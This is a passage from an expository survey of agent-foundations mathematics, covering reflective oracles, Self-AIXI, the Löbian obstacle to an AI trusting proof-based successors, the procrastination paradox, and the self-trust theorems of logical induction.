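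- **Best responses stay in the class.** A program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action, then use the oracle to compare them. The oracle settles exact ties, which no amount of estimation could detect.

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published a solution of this kind in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier paper focused on players who don't know what game they are in, and so did not correctly state and prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the missing proof for repeated games with known rules. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up choosing heads about half the time, although Bayesian reasoning doesn't require them to randomize.

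If the players don't know the game, best responses may not be enough, because a player who wrongly believes that exploring is too dangerous may never learn otherwise. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling. From time to time, the player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current credences, and acts for a while as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within any given margin of the best response approaches 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

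### Why earlier impossibility results don't apply

Several theorems had suggested that no interesting class could contain a grain of truth. John Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, if the class meets certain conditions, players can't all learn to predict each other and also have good responses available. One condition is that for every randomized strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only chooses actions to which the randomized strategy gives substantial probability. The oracle class violates this. It contains a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to predict what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so in some round it chooses an action that this strategy has no chance of taking in that round.

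In another argument, Dean Foster and Peyton Young add a small random amount to each payoff. Rational players in Matching Pennies randomize only if heads and tails are exactly equally valuable to them, and the random amounts make such a tie almost impossible. If the players don't randomize, either they fail to predict each other or someone is missing a chance to win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the payoffs in their games have to be computable, which excludes almost all such random amounts. The oracle can also slightly adjust the players' beliefs, through the probabilities it assigns to programs that never stop, so that the two actions are exactly equally valuable.

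This reply is valid, but it depends heavily on the oracle, which coordinates the players' beliefs more precisely than any separate learning process could be expected to.

### Agents that predict themselves

A universal predictor considers every program that might have produced its data and gives simpler programs more weight. The standard version, Solomonoff induction, isn't computable, so it can't consider an environment that contains the predictor itself. Fallenstein and colleagues suggested a version whose hypotheses are programs with a reflective oracle. The predictor would itself be such a program, so it could predict a world that contains it.

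Self-AIXI, which a group including Hutter proposed in 2023, uses self-prediction to choose actions. AIXI works out the best plan for all its future actions. Self-AIXI instead predicts its later actions from its current beliefs about its own strategy, and chooses the action with the highest expected value given those predictions. This resembles a machine learning technique in which a system does a computationally intensive search for good actions and trains a model on the results, so that it has to search less next time. Wyeth and colleagues think people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

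Such an agent needs a grain of truth about itself, meaning that its beliefs give its actual strategy a positive probability. Otherwise, it may never learn to predict its own behavior. The 2023 work assumed that a class of strategies suitable for this existed but didn't construct one. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the oracle class is suitable. They don't prove that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI. The existing argument for that also requires the agent's strategy to be reasonable in situations it would never bring about, and nobody has shown that any combination of strategies and environments meets this condition.

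All these results about several agents assume that the agents share one oracle. This matters when, for example, two drivers have to choose the same side of the road. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, so there is a reflective oracle for each. If the drivers consult different oracles, one may always go left and the other always right, each certain that the other will choose the same side. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption for separate agents, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. The assumption is more natural for Self-AIXI, because a single agent can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about its environment.

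The original existence proof gave no way to calculate a shared oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, and so are the strategies that use them. An agent that has to act by a deadline could therefore run the calculation and use the latest guesses. However, it could not know how far those guesses were from their final values, and the guarantees of equilibrium and self-knowledge do not apply until the guesses settle.

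## Trusting a successor by proof, and the turn to probability

An agent that must approve a successor by a deadline can't wait for a calculation that settles only in the limit. A proof avoids this problem because its conclusion, once proved, stays proved. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proofs.

Suppose a program controls the valves of a reservoir and must never cause a flood. It reasons in a formal theory T, which includes arithmetic. It may do nothing, which is always safe, or it may take an action, but only after proving in T that the action won't cause a flood. The program can also build a faster successor that reasons in T and follows the same rule. Switching on the successor is an action, so the program first has to prove that nothing the successor does will cause a flood.

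### Why the parent can't check each action

The Vingean principle rules out predicting the successor's actions and proving each one safe, since a parent that could do this would already be as smart as the successor. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it would choose strong moves aimed at winning.

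For agents that use proofs, the principle becomes a rule about what the parent may assume. It can make claims about *every* action the successor might take, but it can't name the action the successor will choose. By inspecting the successor's design, it can confirm that the valves move only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. It can therefore prove:

For every action b, if the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe.

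What it needs to prove is:

For every action b, if the successor does b, then b is safe.

The parent needs to know that whatever T proves is true to get from the first statement to the second. This seems a small step for an agent that already acts on T's proofs.

### Löb's theorem

Prov(A) stands for "T proves A". The logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves "if Prov(A), then A", then T proves A. So unless T proves A, it cannot prove that a proof of A in T would be reliable.

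The proof uses three facts about T:

- **Fact 1.** If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
- **Fact 2.** T proves that if Prov("if A, then B") and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
- **Fact 3.** T proves that if Prov(A), then Prov("Prov(A)").

Assume that T proves "if Prov(A), then A". The diagonal lemma gives us a sentence L that is equivalent, provably in T, to "if Prov(L), then A". T can then prove each of these lines:

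1. If L, then (if Prov(L), then A). This is half of the equivalence.
2. Prov("if L, then (if Prov(L), then A)"), by fact 1.
3. If Prov(L), then Prov("if Prov(L), then A"), by fact 2.
4. If Prov(L) and Prov("Prov(L)"), then Prov(A), by fact 2 again.
5. If Prov(L), then Prov("Prov(L)"), by fact 3.
6. If Prov(L), then Prov(A), from lines 4 and 5.
7. If Prov(L), then A, from line 6 and the assumption.
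8. L, because line 7 is equivalent to L.
9. Prov(L), by fact 1.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

If T could prove "if T proves that opening every valve at once is safe, then it is safe", T could also prove that opening every valve at once is safe. The program would then be allowed to open them all, which would flood the valley. If T could prove the same kind of conditional for every sentence, it could prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. The parent therefore can't justify switching on its successor by appealing to the general reliability of T. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

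The obstacle arises even when the successor only proves theorems. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same theory. If the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine learns that A is provable, but it can't conclude that A is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. The machine has the same trouble with its own proofs. It might have a short proof that an astronomically long proof of A exists, and still be unable to act on A without writing out the long proof.

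### Weaker and weaker successors

Löb's theorem doesn't stop an agent from trusting a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves A, then A", let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor as strong as itself.

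Starting with a stronger theory doesn't prevent this. A parent could use a theory that contains T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest, but it would have to choose one of them for its successor. If it chose the millionth, the line of successors would end after a million more generations. Logicians extend such lists far beyond the first infinite stage, but any descent through the list still ends after finitely many steps.

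The agent can also prove fewer theorems after each step down. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and every strategy eventually wins. T₀ can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can prove it for all heights, because it proves that T₀'s proofs are reliable. An agent that moved from T₁ to T₀ would lose this theorem and many others, even though it was trying to improve itself.

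### Repairs within logic

One repair loosens the rule for acting so far that it permits every action. Under this rule, an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. Then "if T proves that the action is acceptable, it is acceptable" is true by definition, and T can prove it. By Löb's theorem, T can therefore prove that the action is acceptable, whatever the action is.

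Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that do better. One uses a new infinite sequence of theories, each of which trusts the next. The sequence fails if all the theories have the same form. The first theory can then shift any of its own proofs one step along the sequence, so it can prove that the next theory proves matching results. Because it trusts the next theory, it ends up trusting itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

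To prevent this, they had theory number n trust the next one only if n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in set theory. Arithmetic can check this for any particular n, so every agent in the sequence can approve its successor. But arithmetic can't prove the condition for *every* n, because that would prove set theory consistent. The shifting argument therefore no longer works.

The agent ends up with the false belief that set theory is inconsistent. Its starting theory can prove that if the condition always held, the shifting argument would go through and lead to a contradiction. The theory therefore proves that the condition fails somewhere, which means that some number encodes a contradiction in set theory. Yet for each particular number, the agent can prove that the number doesn't encode one, which makes its theory ω-inconsistent.

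In the other construction, the agent aims for κ safe steps instead of permanent safety, where κ is an unspecified number. If κ is above 0 and the successor proves that its action is safe for κ steps, the parent may conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. This is enough for the parent because the handover takes up one step. Every successor can use the same theory, and we can see from outside that the reasoning is correct however large κ is. But the agent knows nothing about κ, not even that it is above 0, and it is unclear what it would mean for a rational agent to believe such a theory.

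Weaver calls both constructions clever but nonstandard, and suspects that any solution to the problem as posed would be nonstandard. His own proposal adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The agent may infer from A that A is assertible, but it may not assume in general that A follows from A being assertible. He also drops the assumption that a sentence containing the predicate must be either true or false. Under these rules, the sentence L, defined as "L is not assertible", causes no contradiction. The system can refute L and prove that if L is assertible, so is a contradiction, but it can't then prove that L is not assertible.

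Weaver's system proves that all its theorems, and its own consistency, are assertible. He then lets an agent act on "A is assertible" whenever it could act on A. This solves the problem of the assistant, since a machine that learns the assistant has proved A can infer that A is assertible. It also helps with the hydras, since an agent that knows it can prove a claim for each particular height can infer that the general claim is assertible. If the base theory's axioms are true, the looser rule doesn't let in false arithmetic, because the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible.

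However, a successor that acts on its own is harder to approve. Suppose the successor needs a proof that its action makes the goal assertible. By trusting that proof, the parent learns only that it is assertible that the goal is assertible. Each generation adds another layer, so a parent needs a looser standard than its successor. To count the layers, Weaver adds unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each larger than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, but any single proof uses only finitely many of the κs, and we could interpret those as, say, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The theory is therefore consistent, though its numbers are as mysterious as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's κ. Weaver also suggests a simpler approach, which is to let the successor think but not act. A program could do this by protecting part of its own code from rewriting.

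### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that in a model based on formal logic, naive designs fail by trusting a successor too little or too much. Either the agent can't justify even obviously safe rewrites, or it can put off an important task forever. They credit the second problem, the procrastination paradox, to Yudkowsky.

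Suppose the reservoir program has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. At each step, it can press the button or leave the task to its next version. It reasons as follows:

1. The next version will act only if it has proved that the button will be pressed, either by itself or by a later version.
2. Whatever the next version proves is true.
3. So the button will be pressed even if I don't press it now.

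The program therefore does not press the button, and its next version reasons the same way. No version ever presses the button, even though every version is certain that it will be pressed.

The mistake is in line 2, which each version applies to the next without end. A chain of weaker and weaker theories avoids this mistake because the chain ends. The version using the last theory has no successor it can rely on, so it must press the button itself. The agent avoids the paradox because its theories weaken at each step. If each version could trust the next with no loss of strength, the chain would have no last member, and the agent would lose this protection.

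The paradox also arises when agents use probabilities instead of proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a series of agents that share a reflective oracle. Each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1. Otherwise, it may either press the button or not. Let bᵢ be the probability that agent i or a later agent presses the button, calculated from agent i's choice and the oracle's answer about later agents.

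If bᵢ were below 1, the probability for the later agents, bᵢ₊₁, would be below 1 too. Agent i would then have to press the button, which would make bᵢ equal to 1. So every bᵢ must be 1. But the argument doesn't require any particular agent to press. The oracle can answer that each agent will leave the button alone and that someone will press it, because each answer depends only on the next one, not on an actual press.

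Christiano's probabilistic logic, the source of the 2013 function, fails in a similar way. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions a separate report by Fallenstein on this case. The belief that someone will press the button, but that no particular agent will, resembles the ω-inconsistent probabilities that the function assigns to statements about its own probabilities. Here, however, the error determines what the agent does.

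Discounting would help. If a press is worth 1 now, 0.9 at the next step, 0.81 after that and so on, waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent presses immediately. Without discounting, pressing and waiting seem equally good, and the oracle may settle the tie either way. Fallenstein suggested proving a general result for agents that care little about the far future. But this excludes some goals that people have. Someone in the discussion asks whether a flourishing civilization that eventually dies out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts forever.

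Another participant found the paradox hard to take seriously, because many ways of reasoning break down in infinite situations and such situations seem unlikely to arise. The reply was that people see at once, even in the infinite case, that the button won't get pressed unless someone presses it, so a formal model of reasoning that doesn't account for this hasn't captured how people reason. That is a fair criticism of the model, but real programs have deadlines and finite lifetimes, and either would be enough to get the button pressed.

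### Armstrong's observation

In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong published his argument that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic agents, an observation Demski and colleagues credit to him. He asked whether Löb's theorem remains true if we replace "T proves A" with "A has a high probability". The probabilistic version would be that if a system proves "if P(A) is at least 0.9, then A", then it proves A.

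The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem fails for the sentence 0 = 1. Suppose the system knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that the probability of 0 = 1 is less than 0.9. Since a false statement implies anything, it can also prove "if P(0 = 1) is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1". If the probabilistic version held, the system would then prove 0 = 1, which a consistent system cannot do.

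The proof of Löb's theorem breaks down for a system that knows its own probabilities only to within a margin. Fact 3 allowed T to conclude from Prov(A) that it can prove Prov(A). This system can only draw a weaker conclusion, such as being almost certain that P(A) is above 0.89 when it is at least 0.9. Let L now be equivalent to "if P(L) is at least 0.9, then A". Because of the margin, line 7 of the proof becomes something like "if P(L) is at least 0.91, then A". This is weaker than L, so line 8 no longer follows.

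This removes an obstacle to trust that came from Löb's theorem. By that theorem, a theory that accepted "if I prove A, then A" for every sentence A would prove every sentence. A probabilistic agent can accept a similar statement about a sentence without having to accept the sentence itself, so the argument against giving a successor equally strong reasoning no longer applies.

But it doesn't show that the agent can trust its successor on questions that matter. The counterexample concerns a sentence that no sensible successor would believe. The reservoir program also shouldn't accept "if P(A) is at least 0.9, then A" in general, because about one in ten statements with a probability of 0.9 should turn out to be false. It needs to establish that letting the successor decide will work well on average. Armstrong's argument contains no agent, no decision rule and no way to compute the probabilities.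 It also doesn't fix a separate problem, which is that the 2013 function gives probability 0 to the general claim that it is accurate about itself.

### Is the obstacle an artefact of the formal set-up?

Late in 2013, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued that the Löbian obstacle was the wrong problem to study. People predict their own future behavior reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and he saw no argument that AI would be different. Programmers also routinely prove facts about programs, although no general method can do this for every program. They succeed because they can choose programs that are easy to reason about.

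Steinhardt suggested that a self-modifying agent could do the same. It could divide the world's possible states into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that a proposed routine might cause. For the reservoir, the groups might be low, medium, high and flooded. If no sequence of moves leads from low to flooded, the new routine is safe, and a computer can check this without any theorem about the reliability of proofs.

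Fallenstein replied that requiring a proof for each modification was where MIRI's work had started. The difficulty arises when the successor designs successors of its own. The first AI can't examine the design of the millionth, which may use principles the first doesn't understand. It has to reason that the millionth AI will be safe because the one before it builds only safe AIs, and so on back to the first. Fallenstein argued that Steinhardt relied on similar reasoning when he inferred that an agent would stay safe if it accepted only modifications it had proved safe. Löb's theorem prevents the agent from drawing this conclusion about its own successors.

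Fallenstein also doubted that human reasoning was reliable enough to serve as a model. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, an August 2013 interview published by MIRI, she considers an AI that rewrites itself billions of times. A risk of error below one in 100 billion at each rewrite would be enough to give its goals a 99% chance of surviving, since the total risk over a billion rewrites would be at most 1%. If the risk at each rewrite were one in a billion and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error over a billion rewrites would be about 63%.

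Fallenstein argued that experiments can't provide this much confidence, because nobody can test in advance how an AI will behave once it is far more intelligent and has spread through the solar system. The only method she knew of that could was formal proof. She asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that makes billions of small changes to itself to become superintelligent. Unless it used formal proofs, she expected it to either lose its values or stop long before it finished.

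Steinhardt had proposed a different tool, a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present one. It could make failures at different steps occur together instead of accumulating separately, which would limit the total risk over a very long period. In the interview, Fallenstein accepted that this would allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but said that most steps would still need extreme confidence.

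In her figures, Fallenstein assumed that a single bad rewrite does permanent damage. She thought this was true of the code that checks whether later rewrites keep the same goals, but not of, say, image processing, where an AI could recover from its mistakes. A proof also shows only that a program meets its formal specification. Luke Muehlhauser, who conducted the interview, pointed out that people need many hours to write a correct specification for a complicated system. Fallenstein expected future AIs to find this easier, but none of the proofs would reveal an error in the original definition of "safe".

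Neither persuaded the other. Steinhardt's main complaint was that MIRI had no concrete example of a system that ran into the obstacle, whereas his own experience in AI and program verification suggested that systems would not. Fallenstein answered that she couldn't give a real example because she couldn't yet describe any real self-improving AI. Christiano agreed that MIRI had overstated the importance of his own theorem, but thought Steinhardt had missed part of its point. No formal theory could yet express the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", which people seem to have no trouble with.

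Steinhardt's example shows that an agent can approve many useful modifications without running into Löb's theorem. Fallenstein's reply applies to successors too complex for their parents to model, which are the ones the Vingean principle matters for. But needing great confidence in a successor doesn't show that formal proof can provide it. People manage without proofs, which suggests looking for a theory of weaker, more ordinary trust.

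MIRI never expected advanced AI to run on logic alone. In the 2015 report on the Vingean principle, it called this unlikely but treated formal proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning about successors. In a 2016 response to the funder Open Philanthropy, MIRI added that the systems it had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. Some still defend requiring a proof for each modification. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in program verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting, because it would let us prove properties of a system that can change itself.

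A reader commenting on Demski's project description, *Seeking collaborators*, asked how much the Löbian obstacle matters, and preferred to assume that some top level of the system stays fixed while everything below it improves. This is close to Weaver's suggestion of protecting part of the code. It would avoid the obstacle, but the protected part would not improve.

Demski has instead given up requiring proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues explain that Löb's theorem seriously obstructed the logical approach, and that Armstrong showed a way around it but did not prove that any property of a probabilistic agent tiles. They set out to prove such results for agents that maximize expected utility.

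## Logical induction: a computable reasoner that trusts its later beliefs

An agent that trusts its successor on the basis of expected utility, without a proof, needs probabilities for the results of calculations it has not done. These include the successor's decisions, since the agent may know all of the successor's code and still not know what the code will output. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

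### Learning by thinking

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between two kinds of uncertainty with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows its program may be unsure of the output because a hidden coin toss determines the input, in which case an observation would settle the question. They may also be unsure because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, which they could work out just by thinking but haven't yet.

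A coherent agent can't be unsure of the digit, because its credences average over logically consistent possibilities and the digit is the same in all of them. If the digit is a 7, the agent must be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A credence of 0.1 is therefore incoherent, although a sensible person would have it before doing the calculation.

Conditionalization doesn't describe how that person learns the answer. When the party planner saw a forecast of rain, it set the row for a forecast of sun to zero and rescaled the other row. With the digit of π, only one row was ever possible. We could add rows for the impossible digits, but probability theory has no rule for dividing credence among possibilities that further thought will rule out.

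The usual Dutch book argument doesn't help either, because its standard is too strict. A bookmaker can win money from any agent by using a logical fact the agent doesn't know, so only an agent that knew all of logic would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require safety only against betting strategies that a computer can work out reasonably quickly.

### A market in sentences

"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's credences as prices. A ticket on a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and a credence of 0.3 means that anyone may buy or sell the ticket for $0.30. The reasoner publishes new prices every day, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every sentence that has a proof in arithmetic of at most n characters.

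A trader is a strategy for deciding how many tickets to buy or sell each day, given all prices up to and including that day's. It is efficient if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Its trades must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

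We don't yet know which sentences are true, so we value a trader's tickets under every assignment of true or false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth under these assignments never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

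Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever. A trader that buys one ticket a day risks $0.50 a day until the theorem prover proves the sentence. From then on, each purchase is certain to gain $0.50, so the trader exploits the market. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true, and their prices are $0.20 and $0.30. Ten tickets on each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

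The criterion has several consequences for the prices:

- **They converge.** If a price kept moving below $0.40 and back above $0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever while never holding more than one ticket.
- **They are coherent in the limit.** Any lasting incoherence would let a trader make the same profit every day.
- **They run ahead of proof.** Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. We can prove it for any particular input by running the program, which may take far more than n days for input n. A logical inductor nevertheless learns the pattern, and its price for the nth case approaches $1 by day n.

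If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches $0.10.

### How the reasoner sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm lists all the efficient traders and combines them into a single firm, which takes on one more trader each day. The firm includes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could exceed the copy's budget. Traders later in the list and copies with larger budgets get less weight, so the firm can never lose more than $2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it contains a fixed fraction of that trader. So the reasoner only has to keep the firm from making unlimited profits.

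Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can't profit. It uses a rule that adjusts each price by the number of tickets the firm would buy at that price, keeping the result between 0 and 1. Because the firm's trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a ticket, buys it for $1 or sells it for $0, so it can't profit whichever sentences are true.

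For example, suppose the firm contains two traders. At price p, one wants to buy 0.8 − p tickets on a sentence and the other wants to buy 0.4 − p, where a negative number means a sale. Together they want 1.2 − 2p tickets, which is zero at a price of $0.60. At that price, the first buys 0.2 tickets and the second sells 0.2, so the firm's net trade is zero.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches for nearby fractions that limit the firm's gain to 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains add up to less than $1 over all time.

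Without continuity, there might be no suitable prices. As we saw, a bookmaker who knows an agent's credence in the sentence G, which is true exactly if that credence is below 0.5, can always win. A trader could do the same by buying a ticket on G at any price below $0.50 and selling one at any other price, so it would trade at every price. A continuous trader must move gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither.

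### Beliefs about present prices

Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be a list of sentences that an efficient program can write out, and let Pₙ be the prices on day n. We choose two bounds, a and b, and a margin that shrinks to zero over time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if Pₙ(Aₙ) is inside the range from a to b by more than the margin, the price of "a < Pₙ(Aₙ) < b" is close to $1. If Pₙ(Aₙ) is outside the range by more than the margin, the price is close to $0. In both cases, the error shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem doesn't apply when Pₙ(Aₙ) is within the margin of a or b.

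This is a computable approximation of outer reflection. The 2013 function had to give probability 1 to every true statement of this form, whereas a logical inductor's probabilities only have to approach 1. The guarantee covers a list of sentences as a whole, so the reasoner could be badly wrong about the probability it assigns to a particular sentence on a particular day.

A logical inductor also becomes right on average about its own prices. Let Eₙ be its expected value for a quantity on day n, and let ≈ mean that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. Then

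Eₙ("Pₙ(Aₙ)") ≈ Pₙ(Aₙ).

The sentence G now has a version for each day. The price of day n's version on day n approaches $0.50 as n grows. If we change the threshold to 0.8, the price approaches $0.80. It gets so close to the threshold that, as far as any efficient trader can tell, it has an 80% chance of being slightly below and a 20% chance of not being below. If the chance of being below looked higher than 80%, traders would buy and push the price up, and if it looked lower, they would sell.

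### Beliefs about later prices

Let f(n) be a day later than n, such as day 2n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Pₙ(Aₙ) ≈ Eₙ("P_f(n)(Aₙ)").

"Logical Induction" calls this "no expected net update", the averaged form of Reflection. If a logical inductor can tell that its later prices for a list of sentences will be 0.9, its present prices for them also approach 0.9. The same holds for expected values of quantities.

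The party planner with the random-number bug satisfied the averaged form for rain, so trust requires something stronger. Roughly, the self-trust theorem states that

Pₙ(A | P_f(n)(A) > p) is at least p.

The exact version replaces the sharp condition "the later price is above p" with a weight w that rises gradually from 0 to 1. If p is 0.70 and the width of the blur is 0.01, w is 0 when the later price is 0.70 or less, 0.5 when it is 0.705, and 1 when it is 0.71 or more. The theorem is then

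Eₙ("w if A is true, otherwise 0") ≳ p × Eₙ("w"),

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows.

It follows from a more general result, which is that for any such weight w, the reasoner's expected value for "w if A is true and 0 otherwise" approaches its expected value for w times the later price of A. Since w is positive only when the later price is above p, that second expected value is at least p times the expected value of w.

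### A trader that would profit from distrust

Suppose a logical inductor kept violating this theorem. A weight ticket pays w dollars, and a joint ticket pays w dollars if A is true and nothing otherwise. If the weight ticket's price today is $0.40 and the joint ticket's is $0.24, the reasoner's credence in A, given that its later price for A will be above 0.70, is only about 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6.

A trader can buy one joint ticket for $0.24 and sell 0.7 weight tickets for $0.28, which leaves it with $0.04. On the later day, the price of A determines w. The joint ticket is then worth w times the price of A, and each weight ticket is worth w. The trader sells the joint ticket and buys back the 0.7 weight tickets.

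| Gain or loss in dollars | Later price of A is 0.70 or less | Later price is 0.705 | Later price is 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trades today | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Sell the joint ticket | 0 | +0.3525 | +0.75 |
| Buy back 0.7 weight tickets | 0 | −0.35 | −0.70 |
| Total | +0.04 | +0.0425 | +0.09 |

The trader gains at least $0.04 each time. If it closes each position before opening the next, its risk stays limited while its profits grow forever. The calculation assumes that the reasoner prices both tickets correctly on the later day, which the theorems about present prices guarantee up to a shrinking error. Garrabrant and colleagues use a general theorem rather than constructing this trader. Under that theorem, today's prices can't keep falling predictably short of the same tickets' later prices.

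These trades resemble the three-bet Dutch book against Reflection. Rescorla objected to that argument because the bookmaker had to know the agent's later credence. Here the later credence is a published price, so the trader can read it.

### A sentence about its own later price

The version of G₁ for logical inductors is a list of sentences, each true exactly when its own price on day f(n) is below 0.5. The theorem prover can refute "the sentence is true and its later price is at least 0.5", so the present price of this conjunction approaches zero. A self-trust theorem with a sharp threshold would therefore be false, just as Reflection for ranges failed for G₁.

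According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the reasoner's credence in such a sentence is very low conditional on the later price being exactly 0.5, because the sentence would then be false. If the condition is only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, the reasoner's credence is about 0.5, because the price could be on either side of 0.5.

These answers are consistent with the theorem because of the blur. Suppose the later price will be 0.50001, which makes the sentence false. With a threshold of 0.5 and a blur of 0.01, w is only 0.001. The joint ticket is worth nothing, but that is only $0.0005 less than half a weight ticket. With a threshold of 0.49 and a blur of 0.005, w is 1 whichever side of 0.5 the later price is on, so the joint ticket is an ordinary ticket on the sentence. It is worth about $0.50, more than the $0.49 the theorem requires.

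*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* explains why the precision is limited. If the present reasoner could condition on the exact later price, it would have more accurate beliefs about these sentences than its later self. It would then be right to distrust its later self, and a good theory of self-trust shouldn't forbid that.

### Comparison with Reflection

| | Reflection | Self-trust of a logical inductor |
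| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent supposes | Its later credence is exactly r | Its later credence is above p, with a blurred threshold |
| Its present credence on that supposition | Exactly r | At least p, minus an error that shrinks to zero |
| When this holds | Always | Eventually, for lists of sentences an efficient program can write out |
| What changes its beliefs | Usually new evidence | New theorems and more computation |
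| Status | A proposed requirement of rationality | A consequence of being hard to exploit |

We can get closer to Reflection by choosing a weight that is positive only when the later price is within a narrow range around r. By the general result, the present credence in A, conditional on the later price being in that range, should then be close to r. This works only if the expected weight doesn't shrink to zero. The theorem compares two products, and if both are tiny, a small error in either can make their ratio almost anything. So, as with the 2013 function, the reasoner can have strange credences conditional on events it considers very unlikely.

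The self-trust theorem is closer to Total Trust, the condition Dorst and colleagues proposed for deferring to a later self that may be unsure of its own credences. In both, if the later estimate is above some level, the present estimate should be too. This condition suits a logical inductor, which knows its own prices only approximately.

The earlier self-referential counterexample to Reflection still applies to exact prices but not to blurred ones. The counterexamples that involve forgetting don't apply here, because the list of theorems only grows and the algorithm has access to all its past prices. Sleeping Beauty's problem doesn't arise either, since the reasoner always knows what day it is.

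The drug LSQ remains a problem for any physical machine that runs the algorithm. The theorems are about the prices the algorithm defines, which may differ from the numbers a damaged computer prints. If a fault will make the computer print 0.99 for "I can fly" this evening, the theorems don't imply that the reasoner should believe it can fly. For the same reason, they don't imply that a logical inductor should trust a successor with different code.

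### Trust in its own theory

The Löbian obstacle arose because a consistent theory can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, but a logical inductor can learn from experience to rely on a theory. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a computable function sets a length for each day, however fast it grows, the price of "arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction up to that day's length" approaches $1. The same is true of any other consistent theory, even one stronger than the theory the reasoner started with. If an efficient program can list a series of inconsistent theories, the prices of claims that they are consistent approach zero, even when the contradictions take a very long time to find.

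The reasoner never becomes certain that its theory has no contradictions of *any* length. The theory can neither prove nor refute this statement, so the reasoner's probability for it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. This improves on the function computable with a halting oracle, which assigned probability 0 to its own theory's consistency.

### What the guarantees leave out

All of these theorems describe what happens eventually, and no program can calculate how long that takes. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any threshold below $1, such as $0.99, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above the threshold if the sentence were provable. We could then search for a proof while checking whether the price was ever too low after one of those days. If the sentence had no proof, its price would settle below $1 and eventually fail one of these checks.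 We could therefore always find out whether a sentence was provable, which is impossible for theories that include arithmetic.

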